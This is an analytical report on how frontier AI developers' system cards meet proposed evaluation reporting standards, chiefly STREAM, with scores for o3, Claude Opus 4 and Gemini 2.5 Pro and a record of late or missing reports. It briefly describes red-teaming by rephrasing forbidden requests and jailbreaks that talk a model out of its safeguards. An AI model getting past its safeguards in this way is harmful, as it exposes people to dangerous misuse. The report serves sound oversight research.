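# How far frontier AI developers' system cards and risk reports meet proposed evaluation reporting standards, 2024 to 2026

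## What developers publish and what the proposed standards ask for

A system card is a public document that an artificial intelligence (AI) developer issues with a new model to describe what the model can do, how the company tested it and what safeguards it has. Companies also call these documents model cards, safety cards or model reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, three of the leading developers, regularly use them to report tests of dangerous abilities, such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. When a company designs and runs a test in private, the card is often the only account outsiders get of it.

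Since 2024, researchers and government bodies have proposed reporting standards, which list what a system card or risk report should disclose about each test. The standards cover the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that a report can meet their standard even if its evaluations are "highly flawed", as long as it gives outside reviewers enough information to find the flaws.

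### System cards, risk reports and safety frameworks

Developers also publish safety frameworks and risk reports, which readers easily confuse with system cards. A safety framework, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework or Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a company's policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if they appear. The company writes it in advance and applies it to successive models. The framework usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must bring in stronger safeguards. In a risk report, a developer argues for an overall judgement of how much danger its models pose, drawing on test results, safeguards and other evidence.

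In its safety framework, a company might, for example, define a threshold for giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, and commit to act if a model crosses it. The system card gives one model's scores on relevant tests, such as a test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a risk report, the company uses those scores, along with evidence on how well its safeguards hold up, to argue for a conclusion about the danger. The border between system cards and risk reports is blurry in practice, because companies also use the test results in their system cards to support claims about risk.

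Companies have also promised to publish certain information, and McCaslin and colleagues cite two such promises from 2025. OpenAI promised to publish the scope of its testing, the capability results for each category of risk it tracks and its reasoning for releasing the model. Anthropic promised "key information" about evaluation and deployment, without sensitive details. An outsider could compare a system card with OpenAI's list and see roughly whether anything is missing. It would be hard to show that Anthropic had broken its promise, since Anthropic decides which information is key.

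### Benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. The main subjects include chemical and biological misuse (ChemBio), cyberattacks, and the ability of AI to improve itself. Developers run these evaluations in three main ways.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, consists of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI used it in 2025 to test its o3 model, after rewriting the questions as open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. Benchmarks are popular because they are easy to repeat and to run on many models, but answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced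 AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that automatic scoring can also lead evaluators to test what a machine can easily score rather than the ability they care about.

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. For example, they might phrase one forbidden request in hundreds of ways to see whether any version gets past a model's safeguards.

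A human uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with the model than with tools they already have, such as internet search. Many of these studies are randomised controlled trials. For its Claude 4 models, released in 2025, Anthropic tested in a controlled trial how much AI assistance helped people with acquiring and planning bioweapons. Of the three methods, uplift studies come closest to measuring what worries governments, which is people doing harm they could not otherwise have done. But they need human participants, so a company cannot rerun them overnight on the next version of a model.

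All of these results depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, computing budget and other settings that testers use to get a model's best performance. Weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. Most scores are also hard to interpret without a baseline, a comparison figure that usually comes from human experts.

### What critics found in the early reports

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, drew up a checklist in 2024 for analysing companies' reports of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. He complained that companies often gave no human baseline, even where it was highly relevant. Without one, a score of 60% on a virology test could mean that the model matches an expert or that it scores below an undergraduate. Other critics noted that companies sometimes described a model as above the human average without saying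 which humans they meant.

Bowen and colleagues also objected in 2025 that some developers published results only for models with safeguards already in place. Such a model may refuse questions it could answer, so its low score is a poor guide to what it would do for a user who found a jailbreak, a way of talking it out of its safeguards. Righetti and Bowen's group both found that basic details of method were missing too, so readers often could not tell whether a low score came from a weak model or from too little effort to draw out its abilities.

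McCaslin and colleagues, who collected these criticisms, were proposing their own standard, and Righetti is one of those colleagues. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a separate study, supports the criticisms. It scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers, on nine components, from 0 for no information to 2 for a comprehensive account. The average was 0.86. Reports scored highest on acknowledging limitations (1.30), followed by what the evaluators had tested (1.25) and how (1.15). They scored poorly on the access and resources that the testers had (0.35), and worst on integrity, which covers how the developer chose the testers and who paid them (0.15). Mistral's report and the one for DeepSeek's R1 model had the lowest average, 0.22, and Google's paper on Gemini 1.5 had the highest, 1.44. Google DeepMind's four documents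 ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so reporting varied widely even within one company. The averages are best read as rough, because the team scored the reports manually with its own template and some of the 20 were general technical papers, but those limits don't explain a gap as wide as the one between 1.30 and 0.15.

Developers left so much out partly because of haste. McCaslin and colleagues describe safety teams and outside evaluators working under intense time pressure to meet commercial release dates. Some details are also dangerous to publish. Companies also have an interest in favourable results, which Staufer and colleagues think gives them strong incentives to game audits and shape what gets reported. A checklist is a good remedy for haste, but it does less to counter these incentives. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's diesel engines as a warning about companies supplying the evidence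 for their own safety claims, but Volkswagen rigged the tests, and a fully completed reporting form would not have exposed that.

Medical researchers faced a similar problem with clinical trials and responded with the CONSORT guidelines, a checklist of what a published trial report should contain. McCaslin and colleagues treat CONSORT as a precedent but concede that not all of its lessons will carry over to AI.

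### The main proposals

The oldest of the proposals is the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. Many of today's documents are still called model cards. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) explains why the original template no longer suffices. The template predates today's general-purpose models, does not tie each claimed ability to a particular benchmark, prompt and scoring method, and has a section for ethical considerations but none dedicated to safety tests.

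The 2025 proposals aim to fill those gaps in different ways. Staufer and colleagues focus on who ran a test, what access they had to the model, and what stake they had in the outcome. Patricia Paskov, Michael Byun and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, wrote a checklist for running capability evaluations rigorously, part of which covers reporting. STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) deals with dangerous capabilities, and its first version covers only chemical and biological (ChemBio) benchmarks. EvalCards are short summary sheets for a model's test results.

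Dhar and colleagues filled in some of these sheets themselves, using what developers had already published. The sheet for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, lists eleven capability benchmarks but gives no metric for six of them. The rows for safety evaluations and outside risk assessments are blank. Much of a template's value is that it makes such gaps visible, since few readers would notice them in a long prose report.

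Official bodies also proposed standards in 2026. In January, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems, including developers. The International Network's document appeared in July on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute. It builds on the NIST draft but is written for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. That month NIST also released a separate draft on public documentation of all kinds of AI models and datasets. This draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), provides fields for developers to fill in.

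| Date | Proposal | Scope | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Model cards (Mitchell and colleagues) | Machine-learning models in general | Basic facts about the model, performance results, ethical considerations |
| April 2025 | Audit Cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Evaluations of AI systems, by developers or outsiders | Who tested, what, how, with what access, integrity of the process, review; plus justifications, assumptions and limitations |
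| 2025 | RAND checklist (Paskov and colleagues) | Capability evaluations | Analysis plan registered in advance, prompting techniques, computing budget, baseline scores |
| August 2025 | STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | ChemBio benchmarks in model reports | Threat relevance; test construction, grading and scoring; model elicitation; model performance; baseline performance; results interpretation |
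| November 2025 | EvalCards (Dhar and colleagues) | General-purpose models | Languages and media tested; benchmark, metric and prompting for each score; safety results; outside risk assessments; a way to challenge claims |
| January 2026 | AI 800-2 draft (NIST) | Automated benchmarks of language models | Practices for setting objectives, running tests, and analysing and reporting results |
| July 2026 | *Best Practice* (International Network) | Automated tests by third-party evaluators | Purpose of the test, settings tried and discarded, whether safeguards were on, uncertainty |
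| July 2026 | AI 300-1 draft (Amironesei and Dunietz) | Public documentation of any AI model or dataset | Identity of the model (required), governance (recommended), evaluation (optional) |

Some of these documents are mainly about how to test. The International Network, for instance, tells evaluators to adjust their prompts on one set of questions and take the final score from another, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using 70 to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final run as a starting point. This advice also bears on reporting, because the Network asks evaluators to record how they split the questions and what they changed along the way. Unless the published report includes that record, readers can't tell whether the score comes from questions that weren't used for tuning.

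The newer proposals mostly agree on the basics. A report should identify the model, describe the test and the settings, and state how uncertain the result is. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's department of innovation and industry (ISED), uses an example to show why uncertainty matters. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect on other questions of a similar kind, so a rival that gets 87 right may be no better. The post also recommends that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer, which most of the technical checklists leave out.

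The proposals differ on whether to cover what a score means for risk. STREAM has a category for interpreting results, while the International Network puts interpretation out of scope, along with red-teaming and uplift studies. That is defensible in a manual for outside testers, who may have no say in whether a model is released. But a developer could follow the manual fully and still not explain why its scores justified releasing the model.

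The standards also cover test types unevenly, with most of the detailed guidance concerning benchmarks. Reporting rules are least settled for uplift studies, the tests that bear most directly on misuse. STREAM (McCaslin et al.) gives these studies only preliminary guidance, in an appendix, and cautions that meeting its first version is not enough for reporting one. Official guidance has only just begun to appear. NIST opened a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* for comment on November 24, 2026, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US agencies now use for AI.)

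Such standards have drawbacks, as most of the people proposing them admit. Amironesei and Dunietz note that longer documents are harder to understand and to keep up to date. ISED warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming or limit innovation. McCaslin and colleagues try to avoid both problems by asking narrow factual questions, many of which a developer can answer in a few sentences, and by letting developers withhold hazardous details if they show them to an independent body. It is not obvious that narrow questions are harder to game, but they make it easier for two readers to agree on whether a developer has answered.

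### Conformity and adoption

Uptake of a reporting standard can mean conformity or adoption. A report conforms when it contains what the standard specifies, whatever the reason. A developer adopts a standard when it says it follows the standard or visibly uses its template.

A developer's report can easily conform to a standard that nobody at the company has read. OpenAI published the system card for o3 in April 2025, four months before STREAM came out. The card stated that the company had turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. This conformed to STREAM on question format, which the standard covers under test construction. McCaslin and colleagues, who wrote STREAM, wanted evaluators to write down what they were already doing, and tested their criteria on existing reports before publishing them, so any careful report was bound to meet some of them.

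The Audit Cards survey shows the same thing on a larger scale. All 20 reports were older than the proposal, so none of the developers or testers could have adopted it, but the average score was still well above zero. If a later report scored 1.2, that would be weak evidence that Audit Cards had influenced it, because several of the earlier reports scored at least that high.

A developer can also announce that it has adopted a standard without conforming to it. Amironesei and Dunietz consider a claim to conform to their document valid only if the process or report in question meets the document's requirements. However, their main template for models has eight fields, and only the one identifying the model is compulsory. The evaluation field is optional, although anyone may write a stricter version of the template for a particular use. A developer could therefore truthfully claim to meet the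 main template in a document that reports no tests.

Adoption is also harder to observe than conformity. Anyone with a checklist can check whether a report conforms to a standard, but if a safety team consulted STREAM while drafting, outsiders could tell only if the company mentioned the standard or copied its layout.

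## Scoring three 2025 reports against the STREAM standard

In October 2025, two months after STREAM came out, three of the people who wrote it scored system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind against it. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) found that each company disclosed some details the others left out, but all three left out a good deal. Even a card that combined the best reporting from all three would have met only 16 of 23 criteria, and half of those only in part.

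All three cards predate STREAM, so the scores are a starting point for judging later cards and not a measure of adoption.

### How STREAM turns a system card into a score

The first version of STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories. Each criterion concerns one kind of detail about a test and has a "minimum" part and a "full credit" part. The table gives one example from each category.

| Category | Number of criteria | Example | Minimum | Full credit |
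|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Sample question | One question and answer, with dangerous parts blacked out if necessary | Whether the question is typical of the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | Answer format | The format, such as multiple choice | Any change to the designer's method, with the reason |
| Model elicitation | 3 | Elicitation techniques | Prompts, sampling method, tools and supporting software, in brief | How testers designed the prompts, limits on computing, settings such as temperature |
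| Model performance | 3 | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | Number of test runs |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human score | The average or another suitable summary | Uncertainty of the human score, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Results interpretation | 5 | Falsification | Results that would have led to a higher risk rating | Whether the developer registered these in advance |

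A developer satisfies a criterion and earns 1 point if it supplies everything in the minimum part and all or most of the full-credit part. The minimum alone earns half a point, and anything less earns nothing. For example, a developer that describes its prompts and tools at length but omits its sampling method (how many answers the testers drew from the model and how they chose among them) scores zero for elicitation techniques, the same as a developer that wrote nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a card detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it satisfies every criterion.

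Scorers may count only what is in the card. If a benchmark's designers have published human experts' scores, a company that uses the benchmark must still repeat them in its card. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, so that they don't miss important information spread across documents.

Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing points if they state in the card that they have shared those particular details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and that body supplies an attestation. Reed and colleagues followed this rule when they scored the three cards, so when a company said it had left out something sensitive, they counted it as present only if a third party had vouched for it.

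STREAM requires some details only where they apply, and an outsider often can't tell whether they do. For example, a company that alters someone else's test is supposed to say so, but a scorer who doesn't know about the change has no reason to mark the company down. McCaslin and colleagues admit that such omissions will often go unnoticed and so may not affect the score.

### Choosing and scoring the cards

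Reed and colleagues chose only three cards, one per company: OpenAI's for o3 (April 16, 2025), Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 22) and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 27). Each card had to be public, describe a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) and contain enough about ChemBio benchmarks for STREAM to apply. The company also had to have voluntarily committed to testing for ChemBio risks.

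The three researchers then went through every ChemBio benchmark in each card. For most benchmarks, two of them worked separately. Each took one criterion at a time, checked its elements against the text, tables and figures, noted the passages that met them, and gave a grade with a short written reason. The criteria on interpreting results apply to a card as a whole, so the researchers graded those once per card.

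All three researchers then met to compare grades. They settled disagreements by discussion where they could and by majority vote in a small number of cases. For each criterion, they also recorded the best grade that any test in any card had earned, which they call "Best Current Practice". Reed and colleagues published the grades and the reasons for them in a spreadsheet alongside the paper.

Before finalizing the grades, the researchers sent each company's safety team a summary and invited objections. This check was useful, but a safety team has good reason to point out details the scorers missed and little reason to object to a grade that is too generous. Any remaining errors are therefore more likely to have made the grades too high than too low.

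### The results

For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one card met the minimum on at least one test. No card met the minimum for the other seven criteria. The best grade was "satisfied" for eight of the 16. On STREAM's points system, the three companies' best grades on each criterion would together earn 12 points out of 23.

Reed and colleagues count 23 criteria, although the checklist has 28. They don't explain the difference, but alternatives within the checklist account for it. Three criteria apply when people grade a model's answers, and another three apply when an AI system does the grading. Three apply if the card includes a human baseline, and two apply if it doesn't. Leaving out one set of grading criteria and the two for cards without a human baseline gives 23.

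The total is lower for some tests. Multiple-choice questions need neither a human nor an AI grader, so all six grading criteria do not apply. A multiple-choice test with no human baseline has only 19 applicable criteria, the total that Reed and colleagues give for two of Gemini's tests.

| Card | Test | Criteria met at least in part | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice across all three | All | 16 of 23 | 70% |
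| OpenAI o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| OpenAI o3 | Long-form Biorisk Questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Subset of LAB-Bench (its highest) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology Capabilities Test and Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (its joint highest) | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Two of the printed totals appear to be swapped. The open-ended version of ProtocolQA needs a grader, so more criteria should apply to it than to the multiple-choice questions of LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks from FutureHouse. If they were swapped, OpenAI's figure should be 48% and Anthropic's 55%. The scores for the two companies' best tests are too close for their ranking to mean much, but both are well above Google's.

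Going from 11 to 16 is easier than going from 16 to 23, because at least one company had already published the kind of detail needed to reach 16. Reed and colleagues call this "low hanging fruit". A developer could often supply a missing detail by copying the number of questions or the human experts' scores from the benchmark's original paper. OpenAI reported one test much more fully than another in the same document, which suggests inconsistency more than a policy of secrecy.

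### How an easier format hid a difference between models

All three companies used versions of biosecurity organisation SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, in which a model has to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its earlier model o1. A reader could reasonably have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this kind of troubleshooting.

OpenAI had used a format in which the model picks the single correct answer to each question. SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer in a list. When SecureBio later tested both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a difference that did not appear in OpenAI's card.

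Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format had reached its saturation point, where better models stop scoring higher. This can happen at a score as low as 59%, because some biology benchmarks level off well below 100%, partly due to errors in their questions or answer keys. Other explanations are also possible. OpenAI used an early variant of the test with slightly different questions, so the answer format was not the only thing that changed. It also gave no confidence intervals, so readers could not tell how large a difference between the models the test might have missed.

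The relevant criterion, 2(ii), covers answer formats. OpenAI met its minimum by stating that it had used single-answer multiple choice. For full credit, a company must also acknowledge any departure from the designer's recommended method and briefly justify it. By doing so in a sentence, OpenAI would have warned readers that a harder version existed and that the equal scores might not mean equal ability. OpenAI gave such an explanation for ProtocolQA in the same card, after making that test harder.

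SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 card came out, so OpenAI could not have cited it. OpenAI could still have discussed what the easier format meant for the results.

Another criterion, 4(iii), covers results under alternative conditions, including other versions of a test, and would have required OpenAI to state whether it had tried any. But a company can comply by saying that it hasn't, and neither criterion would have produced the scores of 44% and 35%, because someone had to run the harder test to get them. Under the scoring system, an unexplained change of format lowers a report's score by at most half a point, even though here it may have concealed the most important fact about the result.

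### Gemini's missing human scores

In its model card, Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six ChemBio tests. The new model did somewhat better on each, but readers can't tell from this comparison whether it had reached a worrying level.

Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts to Google's chart, which had appeared to show routine improvement. With those scores added, the chart showed Gemini 2.5 Pro performing at or above expert level on questions related to biological and chemical misuse. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The human scores came from papers published before Google's card, so Google could have included them without recruiting experts.

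STREAM allows a developer to leave out human scores if it explains why a human comparison would be impractical or uninformative and offers another way to interpret the result. Scores from earlier models can meet the minimum for the second requirement. However, McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing each model only with the last can have a "ratcheting" effect, in which each increase looks small and the total increase goes unnoticed.

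The chart with the added scores favours Gemini on the Virology Capabilities Test, because the human experts answered in a harder format than the model did. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch, which doesn't affect the other five tests. It shows why it makes sense for developers to put the human scores in the card themselves. The company that ran the test knows which version it used, but an outsider who assembles a comparison from several papers can easily combine scores that aren't comparable.

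Google's card was the only one of the three to give labelled confidence intervals for its score on the virology test, but it left out human scores, which OpenAI and Anthropic reported. A reader needs both to judge whether a model has outperformed the experts.

### What none of the three companies disclosed

Reed and colleagues highlight three of the seven criteria that no card met even in part: sample questions, elicitation details and falsification conditions.

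Sample questions matter most for private tests, because readers can't see the questions anywhere else. Anthropic's card described a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions" as covering biological weapons and particular steps in turning an agent into a weapon. Readers can't tell from that description whether the model had to recall facts or plan a course of action, whether the questions were precise or open-ended, or whether a broad summary would have earned as many marks as detailed technical instructions. A high score would be much more alarming in some of these cases than in others.

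Anthropic wrote that the tests in the card informed its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety standard than Claude Sonnet 4. Without a sample question, outsiders have little basis for judging how much weight the private test deserved in that decision.

A published question might help an attacker, or it might end up in future models' training data and spoil the test. Reed and colleagues reply that a company can redact the most sensitive parts, such as a pathogen's name, as OpenAI did in a 2024 study. They also argue that releasing one question carries far less risk of contamination than releasing the whole set. Losing one question matters slightly more in a test of only 33, but Anthropic could publish one and exclude it from the score.

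The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, had also recommended sample questions weeks before the first of the three cards appeared. In March 2025, its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) advised that reports of benchmark tests include one example question, with hazardous information removed.

The problem with private tests extends beyond Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* reviewed eight AI developers' biological-risk tests without using STREAM. It concluded that outsiders know very little about the quality of most tests that lack a public description. The public tests have a different weakness, since models have rapidly reached the top of the scale.

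The three cards gave some basic information on elicitation, but none gave a complete account, even at the minimum level. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research in which techniques such as step-by-step prompting and training a model to use tools each raised scores enough to rival those of much larger models. OpenAI acknowledged in the o3 card that test results are only a "lower bound for potential capabilities". Readers can't judge how far above that bound the true figure might lie unless they know how hard the testers tried.

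Developers may have withheld details because a full account could help attackers or competitors. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish what they can, show the rest to an independent party and have that party attest that the testing followed good practice. This would earn full marks under STREAM while keeping the method private. However, the independent party would need expertise, and probably some access to the model, to judge whether the testers had elicited the model's best performance.

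A falsification condition states what evidence would have changed the developer's conclusion. For these tests, the most important condition is the evidence that would have led the company to rate its model as more dangerous. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher overall rating, so readers can't tell whether, for example, crossing the threshold on three of eight tests would be enough. OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and Reed and colleagues urge it to share them.

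STREAM accepts that companies may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole instead of following a fixed rule. It therefore asks them only to announce an indicative set of results beforehand, which they could depart from if they explained why. This seems a modest request. Without stated expectations, a company can fit its reasoning to whatever results come in.

### How much weight the scores can bear

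All three scorers helped write STREAM. Knowing what each criterion meant probably made their grading more consistent, but outsiders might not reach the same grades. The rubric is detailed enough to help outsiders grade consistently, and McCaslin and colleagues clarified its wording after having five people score two recent cards during drafting. Even so, Reed and colleagues say that some subjective judgement was unavoidable and that reasonable observers could disagree with some of their grades. They don't report how often the two initial readers agreed, although one STREAM criterion covers whether developers report such agreement when people grade a model's answers.

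McCaslin and colleagues' involvement also matters because they drafted STREAM partly by listing common shortcomings in recent system cards, so scoring cards against it will naturally turn up omissions. Those omissions can still matter, and STREAM includes a reason why readers need the information under each criterion. But a score of "16 of 23" depends on which criteria are on the list, and a list with more of the routine details that companies already publish would have produced a higher figure.

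Google's low score calls for some caution because, for lack of time, only one researcher made the initial assessment of the Gemini card, and a single reader is more likely to miss a relevant passage. All three researchers then discussed the card in detail, and Google DeepMind's safety team had a chance to object. One or two missed passages would not close the gap between 5 of 19 criteria on Gemini's best tests and 11 on the other two companies' best tests.

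The sample is small, and Reed and colleagues deliberately chose cards that were among the most detailed of spring 2025. They excluded companies that had published no card for their flagship model or had written too little to score. The results therefore show roughly how far companies with better reporting met the standard, and the industry average was probably lower.

The scoring also covers only benchmarks, so it excluded Anthropic's controlled trial on bioweapons. A company that put most of its effort into such trials, or into red-teaming, would get no credit for describing them well. The scores don't measure how companies reported tests for cyberattacks or other dangers.

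Reed and colleagues write that, overall, cards seem to be becoming more detailed. They may be right, but scoring one card per company at one point in time can't show a trend. Someone would have to score later cards by the same method to find out.

### The search for repeat scorings and adopters

Reed and colleagues recommended that others repeat the exercise with newer models. Web and preprint searches in December 2026 found no second scoring of system cards against STREAM, no later version of the standard, and no system card that cites it. The searches could miss a brief citation in a very long document, so a developer may still have used STREAM. Scoring is slow because each test requires around 20 judgements with written reasons, ideally made by two people independently.

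Two papers from January 2026 cite STREAM. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers independent audits of AI companies, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) covers giving outside testers better access. These citations show that people in the field know of the standard, but they are not evidence that any developer has changed what it publishes.

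The organisations behind STREAM would have good reason to announce an adopter. Reed and Righetti both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) when they scored the cards. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists STREAM among the year's work on biological and other threats, but it says only that GovAI researchers "proposed" the standard and names no company that adopted it. The same report describes GovAI advising AI companies on their safety frameworks, so GovAI had contacts through which to promote STREAM. Its research plans for 2026 include more work on biological risk and on audits of developers, but don't mention a second version of STREAM.

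SecureBio is a similar case, since two of its staff helped to write STREAM. In its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*, SecureBio says that its own assessments follow AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. It doesn't mention STREAM there, although a reader looking for signs of uptake would have expected to find it in that document if anywhere. The omission isn't necessarily a rejection, because SecureBio is describing its work as an outside assessor, and STREAM is mainly a guide to what developers should put in their cards.

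AI developers have adopted SecureBio's tests much more widely than STREAM, the reporting standard its staff helped to write. According to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026), Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI have all cited SecureBio's benchmarks and evaluations in model cards or risk frameworks, and several leading developers license them. The review doesn't mention STREAM, although Donoughe is one of the two SecureBio staff who worked on it. Incentives may partly explain the difference in adoption, since a ready-made test saves a safety team work and gives it a result to publish, while a reporting standard requires the team to explain that result to people who may find fault with it.

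## Which models get a report, and when

Reed and colleagues could score only companies that had published a card for their flagship model. STREAM and the other standards likewise apply only when there is a report to check. A report is most useful on the day the model comes out. If it comes weeks later, people are already using the model, and the company has less reason to revisit its decision to release it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download it, and the developer can't recall the copies if outsiders find a problem in the report.

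### Late, short and missing reports

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations and to be transparent about its risk assessments. In late March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. On April 2, a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model before release and that a card was "forthcoming". A week later Google still hadn't published one, and Fortune called this an apparent violation of the company's promises to governments.

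The card came out later in April, and Fortune reported that an AI governance expert found it meager. Google said it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". The May 9 version of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) scheduled the next detailed technical report for after the 2.5 series became generally available. Calling the model a preview thus postponed the full report, although people were already using the model. The version that Reed and colleagues scored is dated June 27, three months after the release, so even its low score probably overstates how much readers were told at launch.

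Meta and OpenAI drew similar complaints that April. Meta published a card for Llama 4, but Fortune found it about as short and thin as Google's. OpenAI told reporters it had published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Two days after GPT-4.1 came out, OpenAI published its card for o3, which was one of the two best that Reed and colleagues scored, so it evidently could write a detailed report and chose not to for GPT-4.1.

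The record of Elon Musk's company xAI is less clear. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) describes Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, as the first Grok model with any kind of extensive documentation. But xAI had disclosed some safety results before that. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher cites scores for Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 on MASK, a test of how often a model lies. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which tracks and criticises changes to AI companies' safety policies. Both accounts can be true if the earlier disclosures were brief.

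Meta's newer Muse Spark models have cards too. Free Systems' *Model Cards* site, which Campsie and colleagues run, lists versions 1.2 and 1.3. It gives the month each model was released but not the date of its card.

| Company | Release | What the company published | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Short card, with a fuller report promised for later | Late |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Its own card | With the model |
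| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Card and a separate frontier safety report | Same month |
| Google | Gemini 3 Deep Think update, February 2026 | Document on benchmark results; for risk, Google pointed to its tests of Gemini 3 Pro | No new risk results at launch |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | Its own card | With the model |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash, May 2026 | Seven-page card that relies on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Same month |
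| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, April 2025 | No safety report | Missing |
| OpenAI | o3, April 2025 | Detailed card | With the model |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Card of about 28,000 words | Within about a week |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, May 2025 | Detailed joint card | With the models |
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | Short card | Same month |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, August and September 2026 | Cards | Card dates unclear |
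| xAI | Grok 4.1, late 2025 | At least one safety score | Unclear |
| xAI | Grok 4.6, August 2026 | First extensive Grok card | Card date unclear |
| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025 | Card that mentions no safety tests before release | With the model |

Among the American releases in the table, GPT-4.1 and the Deep Think update are the clearest gaps in reporting. Each company defended itself by saying it had not released a new frontier model, so the dispute was more about what counts as one than about delay.

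### Chinese developers

Reports with safety results are much rarer in China. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026 by nine leading Chinese companies: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun. It found a published safety-test result that it could match to the particular model for 31 releases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story. Only nine of those results were available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could match to the model.

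The count covers only publication, so a company that tested every model in private would still score zero. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* raises the possibility that DeepSeek privately tested V3.2, an open-weight model that the company presented as close to the best American ones. But the model's system card doesn't mention any safety testing before release.

The 3.6% figure is also hard to compare with the table above because it is a share of all 857 releases. The nine companies averaged about 95 releases each, so the total must include many small or specialised models, for which an American company might not write a full report either. Some of the releases are also five years old. A count of flagship models from 2026 alone would be a fairer comparison and might give a higher share.

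The absolute numbers don't have this problem. The nine companies had 31 results in almost six years, an average of three or four each, and nine of those results were ready by launch, an average of one each. SemiAnalysis also asked for far less than STREAM does, since a single published result was enough.

### How long the reports are

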